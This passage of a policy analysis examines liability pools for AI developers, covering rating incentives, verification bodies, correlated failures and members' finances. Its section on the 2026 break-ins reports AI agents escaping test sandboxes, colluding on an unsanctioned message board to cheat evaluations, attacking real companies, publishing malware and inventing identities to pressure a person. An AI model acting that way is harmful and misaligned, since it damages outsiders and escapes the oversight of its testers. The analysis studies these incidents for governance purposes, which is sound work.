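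Training is an exception. INPO manages accreditation of utilities' training programmes, and the NRC accepts accreditation as one way to meet its own training rule. Accreditation therefore has some legal value, and the NRC has more influence over the process. It nominates outside experts, who have full votes on the accrediting board, and observes at least one accreditation visit a year. A utility on probation keeps its accreditation while it corrects the problems, so a bad result doesn't immediately put it in breach of the rule.

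Some people have long worried that this arrangement will lead the NRC to rely too much on INPO. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, investigated whether the NRC was substituting INPO's reports for its own oversight and found no evidence that it was. The question may return, because the NRC voted in March 2026 for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) gives the industry's improved performance as one reason. The cut rewards the whole fleet, including its worst plants, and leaves more of the checking to INPO. Meanwhile, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO.

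### When a grade becomes a reason to hide problems

Suppose a firm finds a fault that would lower its grade. Reporting it costs the firm G, the value of the better grade. If the firm hides the fault, an inspector finds it with probability q, and being caught costs the firm F. A firm that considers only money hides the fault if G is larger than q × F.

The South Texas plant would gain about $145,000 (G) by hiding a fault. If inspectors would find the fault one time in five, and the consequences of concealment included a week's shutdown costing $5.9 million, hiding it would cost the plant about $1.2 million on average, so the plant does better to report it.

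Now suppose a good grade protects an AI developer from lawsuits. The developer in the first section has a 1% yearly chance of losing $20 billion to a judgment, so complete protection is worth $200 million a year. With the same one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty for concealing a fault would have to exceed $1 billion to make reporting it more profitable. Few regulators impose fines that large, and the developer's engineers may be the only people who know about the fault.

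A valuable grade also gives the firm more reason to press the rater for leniency, by disputing findings or threatening to take its business elsewhere. If the scoring rule compares firms with one another, as American Nuclear Insurers' does, a developer can also improve its standing by keeping a useful safety technique from its rivals.

Bad grades can still have consequences despite these problems, but the problems are a reason to penalise a fault much less when the firm reports it than when an inspector finds it, as the NRC does. In the example, if the developer lost a tenth of the protection for a self-reported fault, G would fall to $20 million, and a $100 million penalty for concealment would be enough to make reporting at least as attractive as hiding the fault. But a firm could then report its small faults and hide the large ones, so inspectors would still need to look for faults themselves.

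### What passing would earn an AI developer

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would in return be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. They would certify whole companies, including their internal practices, because rules written for particular models would soon be out of date.

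Lawmakers have taken up parts of this idea, often under the name independent verification organisations (IVOs). Much of what follows comes from *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* by Weil (2026), a critic of the approach.

| Measure | Who assesses the developer | Legal benefit of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Private body authorised by government | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse |
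| California SB 813, as Weil describes it | Private body accredited by the attorney general | Shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut pilot, enacted in spring 2026 | One of up to five bodies approved by the state | Some help in court, short of a full shield |
| Illinois audit duty (SB 315) | Outside auditor | None evident beyond complying with the duty |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | Licensed IVO that the developer retains | None that Weil describes |

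Weil wrote in late July that California's SB 813 had failed, but the governor reportedly signed a bill with that number in September, along with AB 1405. The signed version of SB 813 may not include the shield. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state but would not have rewarded developers that pass an audit.

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers pay licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. An audit requirement like this one or Illinois's gives a developer less reason to cheat than a liability shield does, because the developer must undergo the audit either way, but it also gives the developer less to gain by doing well.

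Another drawback of a shield, Weil argues, is that it replaces a broad reason to reduce risk by any worthwhile means with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the certificate. A developer with complete protection would no longer save $100 million a year by adopting the safety measure in the first section, unless the certifying body required it.

A shield would also weaken a liability pool, for the same reason that failed lawsuits would. Ball's shield covers only misuse by customers, so it apparently wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer. But if more than $60 million of the $100 million a year saved by the earlier $40 million inspection came from preventing such misuse, the shield would reduce the members' savings below the cost of the inspection, and they would stop paying for it.

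Ball could reply that developers join only if certification is worth something to them, so certifying bodies can ask for real improvements in return. This holds when developers fear lawsuits. But if victims would win only one case in ten, complete protection in the example would be worth $20 million a year instead of $200 million, and no developer would accept a $300 million safety measure to get it.

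### Who should choose the rater?

Under most of these measures, the developer would choose and pay the body that assesses it. Weil compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid agencies to rate them and could shop for the best grade. Competition between agencies, which should have improved their work, pressured them to be lenient.

Developers who shop around can get undeserved good ratings even if every assessor is honest. Suppose an honest assessor mistakenly passes a dangerous developer 10% of the time. If the developer needs only one pass and can try five assessors, the number Connecticut may approve, its chance of passing is 41%, assuming the assessors' mistakes are unrelated. Requiring developers to publish every assessment they commission, including failures, would remove most of this advantage, as would having the state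 assign the assessor.

Supporters of IVOs expect governments to license them and revoke the licences of any that grade too easily. Weil answers that a government able to judge the assessors wouldn't need to outsource the work. This goes too far, because a regulator could recheck a small sample of assessments with far fewer experts than it would need to do them all. His objection is stronger for rare catastrophes, where a lenient assessor might work for decades before an accident revealed its leniency.

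Weil offers crash tests as a counter-example. American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars, and they want accurate ratings because they pay claims after crashes. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that insurers founded the institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted, and that its work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the century. Better roads and seat-belt laws also contributed. All three writers have ties to a company in the AI insurance business.

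Besides who pays, another difference is who controls the evidence. The institute can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's help, so a carmaker can't hide a weak door frame from the test. A frontier developer, however, might leave an embarrassing log out of the records it gives a rater.

The product tester Underwriters Laboratories is a harder case for Weil, because manufacturers pay for its tests and the system still works reasonably well. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, and he thinks it earned its authority while it was accountable to them. He adds that people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want honest tests. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who bought nothing from the developer.

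Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers assess the risks. Insurers could hire the same experts as an IVO and would lose money if the experts were wrong. But developers would choose their insurers too, and Trout cites critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that ignored a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Weil concedes that for the most extreme losses an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt long before covering them. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

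The other members of a liability pool have much more at stake in a catastrophe, which makes them better clients for a rater than the developer itself. But they are biased too, because an unfairly harsh grade for a competitor would reduce what they owe. In the first section's example, four developers owed $20 billion each. If a bad grade doubled one developer's weight in the formula, it would owe $32 billion and the other three would each owe $16 billion, or $4 billion less than before.

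A pool could reduce both biases by funding the rater from compulsory dues and giving members no say in individual grades. The pool's board would also need some voters who owe nothing under the formula, just as NRC nominees vote on the board that accredits training at nuclear plants.

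## What if several developers fail for the same reason?

A pool can pay for one member's catastrophe because the other members still have money. In the first section's example, one developer left $80 billion of damages unpaid, and the other four owed $20 billion each. If two of the five each caused a $100 billion catastrophe in the same year, the other three would owe $160 billion, or about $53 billion each. If all five did, no members would be left to cover the unpaid damages, and victims would collect no more than they would without a pool.

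Ordinary insurers have the same worry. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to *The coverage gap*. But the article argues that they can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

### What correlation does to a pool

Suppose a pool has n similar members, and each member's yearly loss has variance σ², which measures how widely the loss swings around its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' losses. It is 0 when the losses are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. The total loss has variance nσ² from the members separately, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss, which is what each member pays if they split everything equally:

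σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The table gives this as a fraction of the variance a member would face alone. The last column is for a pool the size of the American reactor fleet.

| ρ | 5 members | 95 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If members' losses are unrelated, pooling among 95 members removes about 99% of the variance in each member's share of the losses. If the losses have a correlation of 0.5, it removes slightly less than half, about the same as pooling between two members with unrelated losses. So recruiting more developers would do little for an AI pool if their failures had common causes.

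Suppose each developer has a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the correlation ρ between developers is 0.5, then in a year when one developer has a catastrophe, any other has about a 51% chance of having one too. If ρ is 0.1, the chance is about 11%. The industry's average yearly cost is the same in both cases, but at the higher correlation it falls in fewer and much worse years.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. The available evidence is about smaller failures, mainly models' mistakes on tests and the break-ins of 2026.

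### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the models may have similar blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging the three models' forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors, while averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 removes more than half.

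*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so the members of a pool made up of the best developers may be more likely to fail together. In one of its datasets, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a link between the two. Copying probably makes models' errors more similar. Two closely related Meta models gave the same answer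 to 97% of the questions they both missed, and a developer that trained its model on a rival's answers might pick up the rival's weaknesses.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests, since every good model will appear to make the same error when a test's official answer is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 46 science questions and found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but it had only 12 shared errors to study and the result was not statistically significant.

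It would also be a mistake to put 0.77 into the pool formula, because a catastrophe takes more than a model's error. Somebody also has to give the model access to something dangerous, and the safeguards around it have to fail. Access and safeguards differ more between companies than the models' answers do, so catastrophes are probably less correlated than test errors, though the correlation could still be high enough to hurt a pool.

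### Suppliers, thieves and attackers

Developers can also fail together because they buy from the same suppliers. Several rent computing power from the same few cloud companies, so a break-in at one of those companies could expose them all. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a commercial software package that OpenAI used internally. Any other developer running that package would have had the same flaw until the vendor fixed it.

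Developers that share an evaluator can also fail for the same reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR among OpenAI's outside assessors, and METR also works inside Anthropic. A single inspector reduces free-riding, but if it misses a given hazard 20% of the time, there is a 20% chance that the hazard goes unnoticed at all five developers it inspects. If each developer had its own inspector, the inspectors' mistakes were unrelated, and they shared their findings, that chance would fall to 0.03%. Real inspectors use similar methods, so their mistakes would overlap and the gain would be smaller. Five inspectors would also cost five times as much.

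Thieves might copy one developer's model and use it to do harm. That would be one company's failure, but thieves would then have reason to try the same method on the other developers.

A single attack that uses several developers' models is less of a problem for the pool. If two developers shared the blame for $100 billion of harm, they would pay $20 billion each. The other three would also owe $20 billion each, the same amount they would owe if only one developer were to blame. The courts would have a harder job, though, because they would have to divide the blame.

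### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all broke into outsiders' computers while testers were measuring their hacking skills. Most of the break-ins had a common cause. Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran tests for all four developers in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An error in the set-up gave the models internet access they should not have had.

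Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which its models affected real systems. In the first, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

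The mistaken name affected other developers too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had also attacked a real website whose name matched the test's fictional target. Google's Gemini guessed a password at a real company in May for the same reason, and in other runs it used login details it had found online to get into two more companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access, Fortune (2026) reported. In a statement quoted by The News International, Meta called the case similar to the other companies' incidents.

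| Incident | Who ran the test | How the models got online |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Agents got around the controls |
| Anthropic's four cases, the earliest in January | Irregular | Set-up error |
| OpenAI model attacks a website | Irregular | Set-up error |
| Meta model breaches an outside service | Irregular | Set-up error |
| Gemini enters three companies, May | Irregular | Set-up error |
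| OpenAI's and another laboratory's models go beyond a test, July | UK AI Security Institute | Testers allowed it |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all its customers' disclosures to one issue, which it says began with a "single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says that each of its first three cases used a different scenario. These accounts conflict, possibly because the name clash was confined to one scenario while the open connection affected several. Irregular also says that models from different developers attacked the same real domain. If those developers shared a pool, the victim would have claims against several members at once.

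Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish thousands of simulations.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face happened in OpenAI's own tests, where agents found and exploited security flaws to reach the internet. Irregular was not involved. The agents left messages for one another on an improvised board, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) call "unsanctioned" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many were looking for answers to their test.

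In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools, but it didn't clearly explain what uses were allowed. It found 19 events that went beyond the test, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another laboratory's models. In one, Sol reused a login token that the other laboratory's agent had left exposed. One developer's agent can therefore make another's behave worse, even when nobody planned for them to interact. The other laboratory was probably Anthropic, which has since reviewed a case from the institute's tests. In that case, Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a person into accepting malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

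### A cause beneath the causes

The incidents may have more in common than the table shows. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Two of Anthropic's cases also began when Claude couldn't reach its intended target and looked for another one.

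Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It changed its mind in September, after a longer investigation, and blamed the models' recklessness and their habit of explaining away evidence that the targets were real. It then built tests that recreated parts of these incidents and of other companies' incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models, and in one test it was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved this way about 30% of the time.

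This suggests that models from both developers will sometimes go outside the task's limits when they get stuck, perhaps because both companies reward models in training for finishing tasks. The evidence is thin. It comes mostly from the companies, and Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and didn't find one. Google says that Gemini stopped by itself in all three of its cases, so the models don't all respond alike. But if this is right, better-isolated tests would remove one shared cause of failure but not this one.

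### Reactors share defects too

Reactors in a liability pool also share flaws, such as the valves that stuck at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island and the cracked nozzles that several owners found in 2001 and 2002. But their losses happen at different times, because a valve that sticks in Ohio doesn't make another stick in Pennsylvania. The industry therefore had 18 months between the two valve incidents to pass on a warning.

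Nuclear reactors usually fail together only when something outside them hits them all, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. An attacker who finds a flaw in software that AI developers share can use it against all of them on the same day.

Irregular's error was more like a reactor defect. It apparently let a Claude model onto the internet in January, others from April, and Gemini in May, but neither Irregular nor its customers reported a problem until July. A warning in January could have prevented most of the break-ins.

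### Why a shared flaw is a reason to warn rivals

Correlated failures make a pool worse as insurance, but they can make it more valuable for a member to warn the others about a flaw. Suppose a developer with $100 billion finds and fixes a flaw that its four rivals also have. In 1% of years, an attacker would exploit the flaw at all four rivals, and each would cause $100 billion of harm and pay $20 billion. The developer that fixed the flaw would be the only member left to cover the remaining $320 billion, and it would lose its entire $100 billion. Warning its rivals would therefore save it an average of $1 billion a year. If only one rival had the flaw, the developer's share would be $20 billion, and a warning would save it an average of $200 million a year.

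Without a pool, the warning would save the developer nothing in damages, and the developer might gain the rivals' customers by staying silent. The extra incentive from a shared flaw depends on the developer's wealth. A developer with only $20 billion would lose all of it whether the flaw was shared or limited to one rival, so a shared flaw gives it no more reason to speak up.

Members would also have more reason to listen to each other. If a rival reports a flaw that your models probably share, the report might prevent a catastrophe of your own, with or without a pool.

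Rare faults are also easier to find with pooled records. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that ran 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of finding an incident in its own logs. Five developers that each ran 5,000 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one in their combined logs. Pooling helps here only because the developers share the fault, and someone still has to read the logs.

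Warnings spread quickly in July once people started looking, even without a liability pool. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and had found its first three cases by July 24. It told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on July 29. Before the scandal, though, warnings had not spread even within one company. A team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July didn't know what it meant.

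Public warnings were much slower. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July. Google confirmed its cases only on September 18, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had thought the cases didn't warrant disclosure because they did no harm to the hacked companies. In August, Irregular wouldn't say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later explained that it had held back its own report until its customers had commented.

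A pool might give members a reason to search for shared faults before a scandal, but it could also make them careful about what they put in writing. A developer that ignored a written warning would find it harder to defend itself in court, and the other members would pay part of the judgment.

A supplier like Irregular would be a problem for a pool because it can cause accidents at several developers but has far less money than any of them. Its latest reported funding round raised $80 million. National Law Review warns that responsibility becomes fragmented when a developer, an evaluation company and a customer each control part of a system. The Price-Anderson Act avoids much of this by covering a reactor's suppliers along with its owner. An AI pool could do the same, and in return require any evaluator that finds a fault in a shared test to tell every member within days.

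## Could the members pay, and would paying bring them down?

Even when only one developer causes a catastrophe, the others still have to find the money. In the earlier examples, every developer could pay $20 billion, but the real companies' finances differ widely. In late 2026 one developer had almost $250 billion on hand, while another probably had less than a fifth of that and was spending it quickly.

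Suppose a pool has five members: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and a hypothetical start-up with no money. If the start-up causes the harm, the other four owe the whole bill.

### What the four have

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.1 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts in its share-sale filing (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026). Those figures are out of date, because its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17.0 billion. The newer accounts are unaudited (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), but they are a better guide to what it could pay now. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September (CNN Chile, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, 2026).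 In November it raised $91.6 billion by listing its shares and another $26.0 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies (Anthropic, 2026). Added to the September balance, that makes $249.5 billion before fees.

OpenAI is private and doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from leaks and investor presentations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the loss. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

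OpenAI had just over $73 billion in cash at the end of March, the latest balance made public (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). It had burned $3.7 billion by then, which leaves about $41 billion of the year's expected burn still to come. Subtracting that and adding the $11 billion it reportedly raised in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*) gives roughly $43 billion at the end of 2026. The true figure is higher if other investors have paid in since March.

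Alphabet and Meta make large profits from advertising. The table uses their 2025 figures, so it probably understates their revenue. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it uses third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Developer | Money on hand | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $249.5bn | $67.8bn |
| OpenAI | about $43bn | $40bn |
| Alphabet | $127bn | $403bn |
| Meta | $82bn | $201bn |

SpaceX, which owns xAI, would be another obvious member. It raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), but it also has to fund its rocket and satellite businesses.

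### Three bills

The next table divides losses of $20 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion among the four, first equally and then in proportion to revenue.

| Developer | $20bn, equal | $20bn, by revenue | $100bn, equal | $100bn, by revenue | $1tn, equal | $1tn, by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5bn | $1.9bn | $25bn | $9.5bn | $250bn | $95bn |
| OpenAI | $5bn | $1.1bn | $25bn | $5.6bn | $250bn | $56bn |
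| Alphabet | $5bn | $11.3bn | $25bn | $56.6bn | $250bn | $566bn |
| Meta | $5bn | $5.6bn | $25bn | $28.2bn | $250bn | $282bn |

All four members could pay their share of the $20 billion loss, whether shares are equal or weighted by revenue. At $100 billion, OpenAI is the weak member if the shares are equal. It could pay its $25 billion, but that is more than half of its estimated cash and enough to fund its losses for seven and a half months of 2027. With revenue weighting it owes only $5.6 billion, and Alphabet, which can best afford it, pays more than half of the total.

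None of the four members could pay an equal share of $1 trillion out of cash, and together they have about $500 billion. Anthropic comes closest, but the payment would take nearly all its cash, and it has also promised to spend $69.8 billion, mostly on computing, within 12 months of September. If the shares were weighted by revenue, Anthropic could pay its $95 billion, but Alphabet would owe more than four times its cash. Alphabet's stock is worth trillions, so it could in principle raise the money by issuing more, if investors would buy it just after a trillion-dollar disaster.

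These results depend heavily on which revenue counts. Friedman suggested using revenue from AI products, which Alphabet and Meta don't report separately. If Google's AI products brought in $40 billion a year and Meta's $12 billion (both numbers are invented), Anthropic's share of a $100 billion loss would rise from $9.5 billion to about $42 billion, and OpenAI's from $5.6 billion to $25 billion. Most of the bill would move from two companies with advertising profits to two that mainly sell AI. A statute would have to define the revenue that counts before an accident, because tens of billions of dollars would depend on the definition afterwards.

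### How one bill could bankrupt several members

An assessment would come at a bad time, because the catastrophe that triggered it would also frighten investors and customers, and developers that lose money rely on both.

Investors can change their minds within weeks, even without a disaster. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By November, after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% in a day, some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A company that burns more than $3 billion a month has less time to wait for a better market than one with plenty of cash.

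Suppose OpenAI had to pay $25 billion at the start of 2027 and also burned the $40 billion it expects to. It would need $65 billion and have $43 billion, so it would have to raise $22 billion. Selling new shares at its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion would dilute the existing owners by 1.7%, or by 5.5% if the valuation had fallen by 70%. Owners would accept either over bankruptcy, so a large bill doesn't by itself ruin a company that investors still believe in. The danger is that nobody will buy shares at any price until they know whether the government is about to restrict the industry.

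Customers might leave too. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If a rival's catastrophe cut that by 30%, to $57 billion, revenue would no longer cover the $69.8 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend for the year, let alone salaries. Anthropic's cash would cover the gap for several years. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised cloud companies about $665 billion, and it has a much smaller financial cushion.

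Reactor owners are in a safer position. The maximum premium is $158 million per reactor. At the electricity price used earlier, a large reactor earns that much above its variable costs in about six months, and its owner has seven years to pay. People also keep buying electricity after an accident at another company's plant.

The pool itself could also spread defaults from one member to another. If OpenAI defaulted on its $25 billion and the law made the others cover it, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta would owe $33.3 billion each. If Meta then defaulted as well, Anthropic and Alphabet would owe $50 billion each. Lenders would anticipate this and might charge every member more as soon as one looked weak, which would make further defaults more likely. Weighting shares by revenue protects the weakest member but makes the pool depend on Alphabet. A law can stop this chain of defaults by making each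 member liable only for its own share, but then the victims lose whatever a defaulter owed.

The members also own parts of one another. Google bought some of the $26.0 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately in November. The stress test above counts Google's payment in both Anthropic's $249.5 billion and Alphabet's $127 billion, because Alphabet's figure dates from before the purchase. This double counting can't exceed $26 billion, but it would be much larger if a regulator measured ability to pay by total assets, since Alphabet's assets include its Anthropic shares. Those shares would lose value when Anthropic paid its own assessment, at the same time that Alphabet needed to sell them.

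Anthropic has also committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, Rijo reports. If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, Google would lose an investment and a very large customer, and would then owe money to the pool.

These ties have one advantage for monitoring. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, an accident that wiped out Anthropic would cost Google $150 billion, six times its equal share of a $100 billion loss. A shareholder that size has a strong reason to ask how Anthropic tests its models, even without a pool.

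### How other pools protect their members

State guaranty associations, on which Friedman models his proposal, can charge an insurer only a limited amount each year, in most states 1% or 2% of the premiums it collects there. If a failure costs more than the association can collect in a year, it collects the rest in later years. It can usually also postpone an insurer's charge if paying would leave the insurer dangerously weak. In many states, insurers can recover much of the cost through higher prices or lower taxes, so their customers or the state bear part of it.

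Capping the four developers' payments at 2% of revenue would bring in $14.2 billion a year. OpenAI could easily pay its $0.8 billion share, but the pool would need just over seven years to collect $100 billion and 70 years to collect $1 trillion. Price-Anderson also caps yearly premiums.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when American banks fail, exhausted its fund during the financial crisis. In 2009 it charged banks a special assessment of about $5.5 billion, then told them to pay roughly three years of ordinary premiums in advance, which raised about $46 billion. Banks could record the advance payment as an asset and count it as an expense gradually, so the FDIC got cash at once without wiping out the capital of banks that were already weak.

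After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC paid depositors first, then set out to recover about $16 billion from banks over eight quarters, mostly from the largest ones.

Advance payment suited banks because they had plenty of cash and little capital to spare. OpenAI has the opposite problem, since investors value it at more than $1 trillion but it spends its cash quickly. Spreading the bill over time, as the FDIC did after 2023, would help it much more than advance payment.

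A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial trade and pays one if the other can't. Before any default, its members post collateral against their own trades and pay into a shared default fund.

In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts on his own account, defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow, and it widened sharply. After the clearing house had used up his collateral and sold his positions, €114 million of losses remained. Nasdaq paid €7 million, and the default fund paid the other €107 million, about two-thirds of what it held. Nasdaq then asked the other members to refill the fund within days.

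The fund had enough money to cover the loss, and the market kept running. But the other members paid 15 times as much as Nasdaq, although Nasdaq had decided how much collateral to ask Aas for. An AI pool that hires a manager to inspect developers should therefore make the manager bear part of any loss. The request to refill the fund was itself an assessment, and it came just after the members had taken a loss. It was small enough for banks and energy companies to absorb, but a request for another $25 billion might be too large.

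### Paying before a loss or after it

Collecting the money in advance removes the risk that members will have spent it before it is needed. It also makes the eventual wrongdoer contribute, whereas that member may have nothing left to pay if the pool collects only after the harm. The drawbacks are the cost and the time needed to build up the fund.

Suppose the four developers and the start-up build a $100 billion fund over ten years. If each of the five has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, there is a 22% chance that one happens in the first five years, when the fund is at most half full. New York's bank fund had this problem when member banks failed in 1841.

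Holding a full fund would cost its members $8 billion a year if the fund earned 4% in government bonds and they could earn 12% by investing the money in their own businesses. That is more than the average yearly loss the fund insures against, which is about $5 billion, although victims might still think this worthwhile.

Members could instead pay banks to promise the money. A letter of credit obliges a bank to pay when the pool asks, and the bank then recovers the sum from the member. At a fee of 1% a year (an invented figure), guaranteeing a $25 billion share would cost $250 million. But banks may not be willing to promise that much. Anthropic, the richest of the AI companies in this test, had $14.8 billion of available credit at the end of September, according to the Chinese site 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026). That is well short of one $25 billion share.

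A small fund backed by assessments seems the most practical combination. Five billion dollars would cover the first weeks of emergency claims, and holding it would cost the members about $400 million a year on the same assumptions. It would also give the pool money that no member could withhold after an accident.

### What victims give up

A yearly cap makes victims wait, and a cap on the total leaves some of them unpaid. Price-Anderson has both.

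Victims would lose money by waiting. Under the 2% cap, the victims of a $100 billion catastrophe would receive $14.2 billion a year for about seven years. At an interest rate of 5%, those payments would be worth about $82 billion on the day of the accident. A hospital patient or a firm that has lost its computer systems also can't wait seven years, even with interest.

Victims might not receive more if the pool demanded everything at once. If it charged equal shares with no yearly limit and OpenAI defaulted, victims would collect $75 billion promptly, plus whatever they recovered from OpenAI's bankruptcy. Whether the yearly limit is better for them depends on how likely such a default is and whether the other members would have to cover it. For a $20 billion loss, which all four members could pay from cash, a limit that low would delay payment without helping victims. It would make more sense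 to set the yearly limit high and let a public authority postpone payments for a member that shows it can't pay.

A cap on each member's total liability also weakens its reason to monitor, as the prospect of bankruptcy does. If the law limited each member to $5 billion, a member whose share would otherwise be $25 billion would save only a fifth as much by preventing the accident.

### Borrowing from the government

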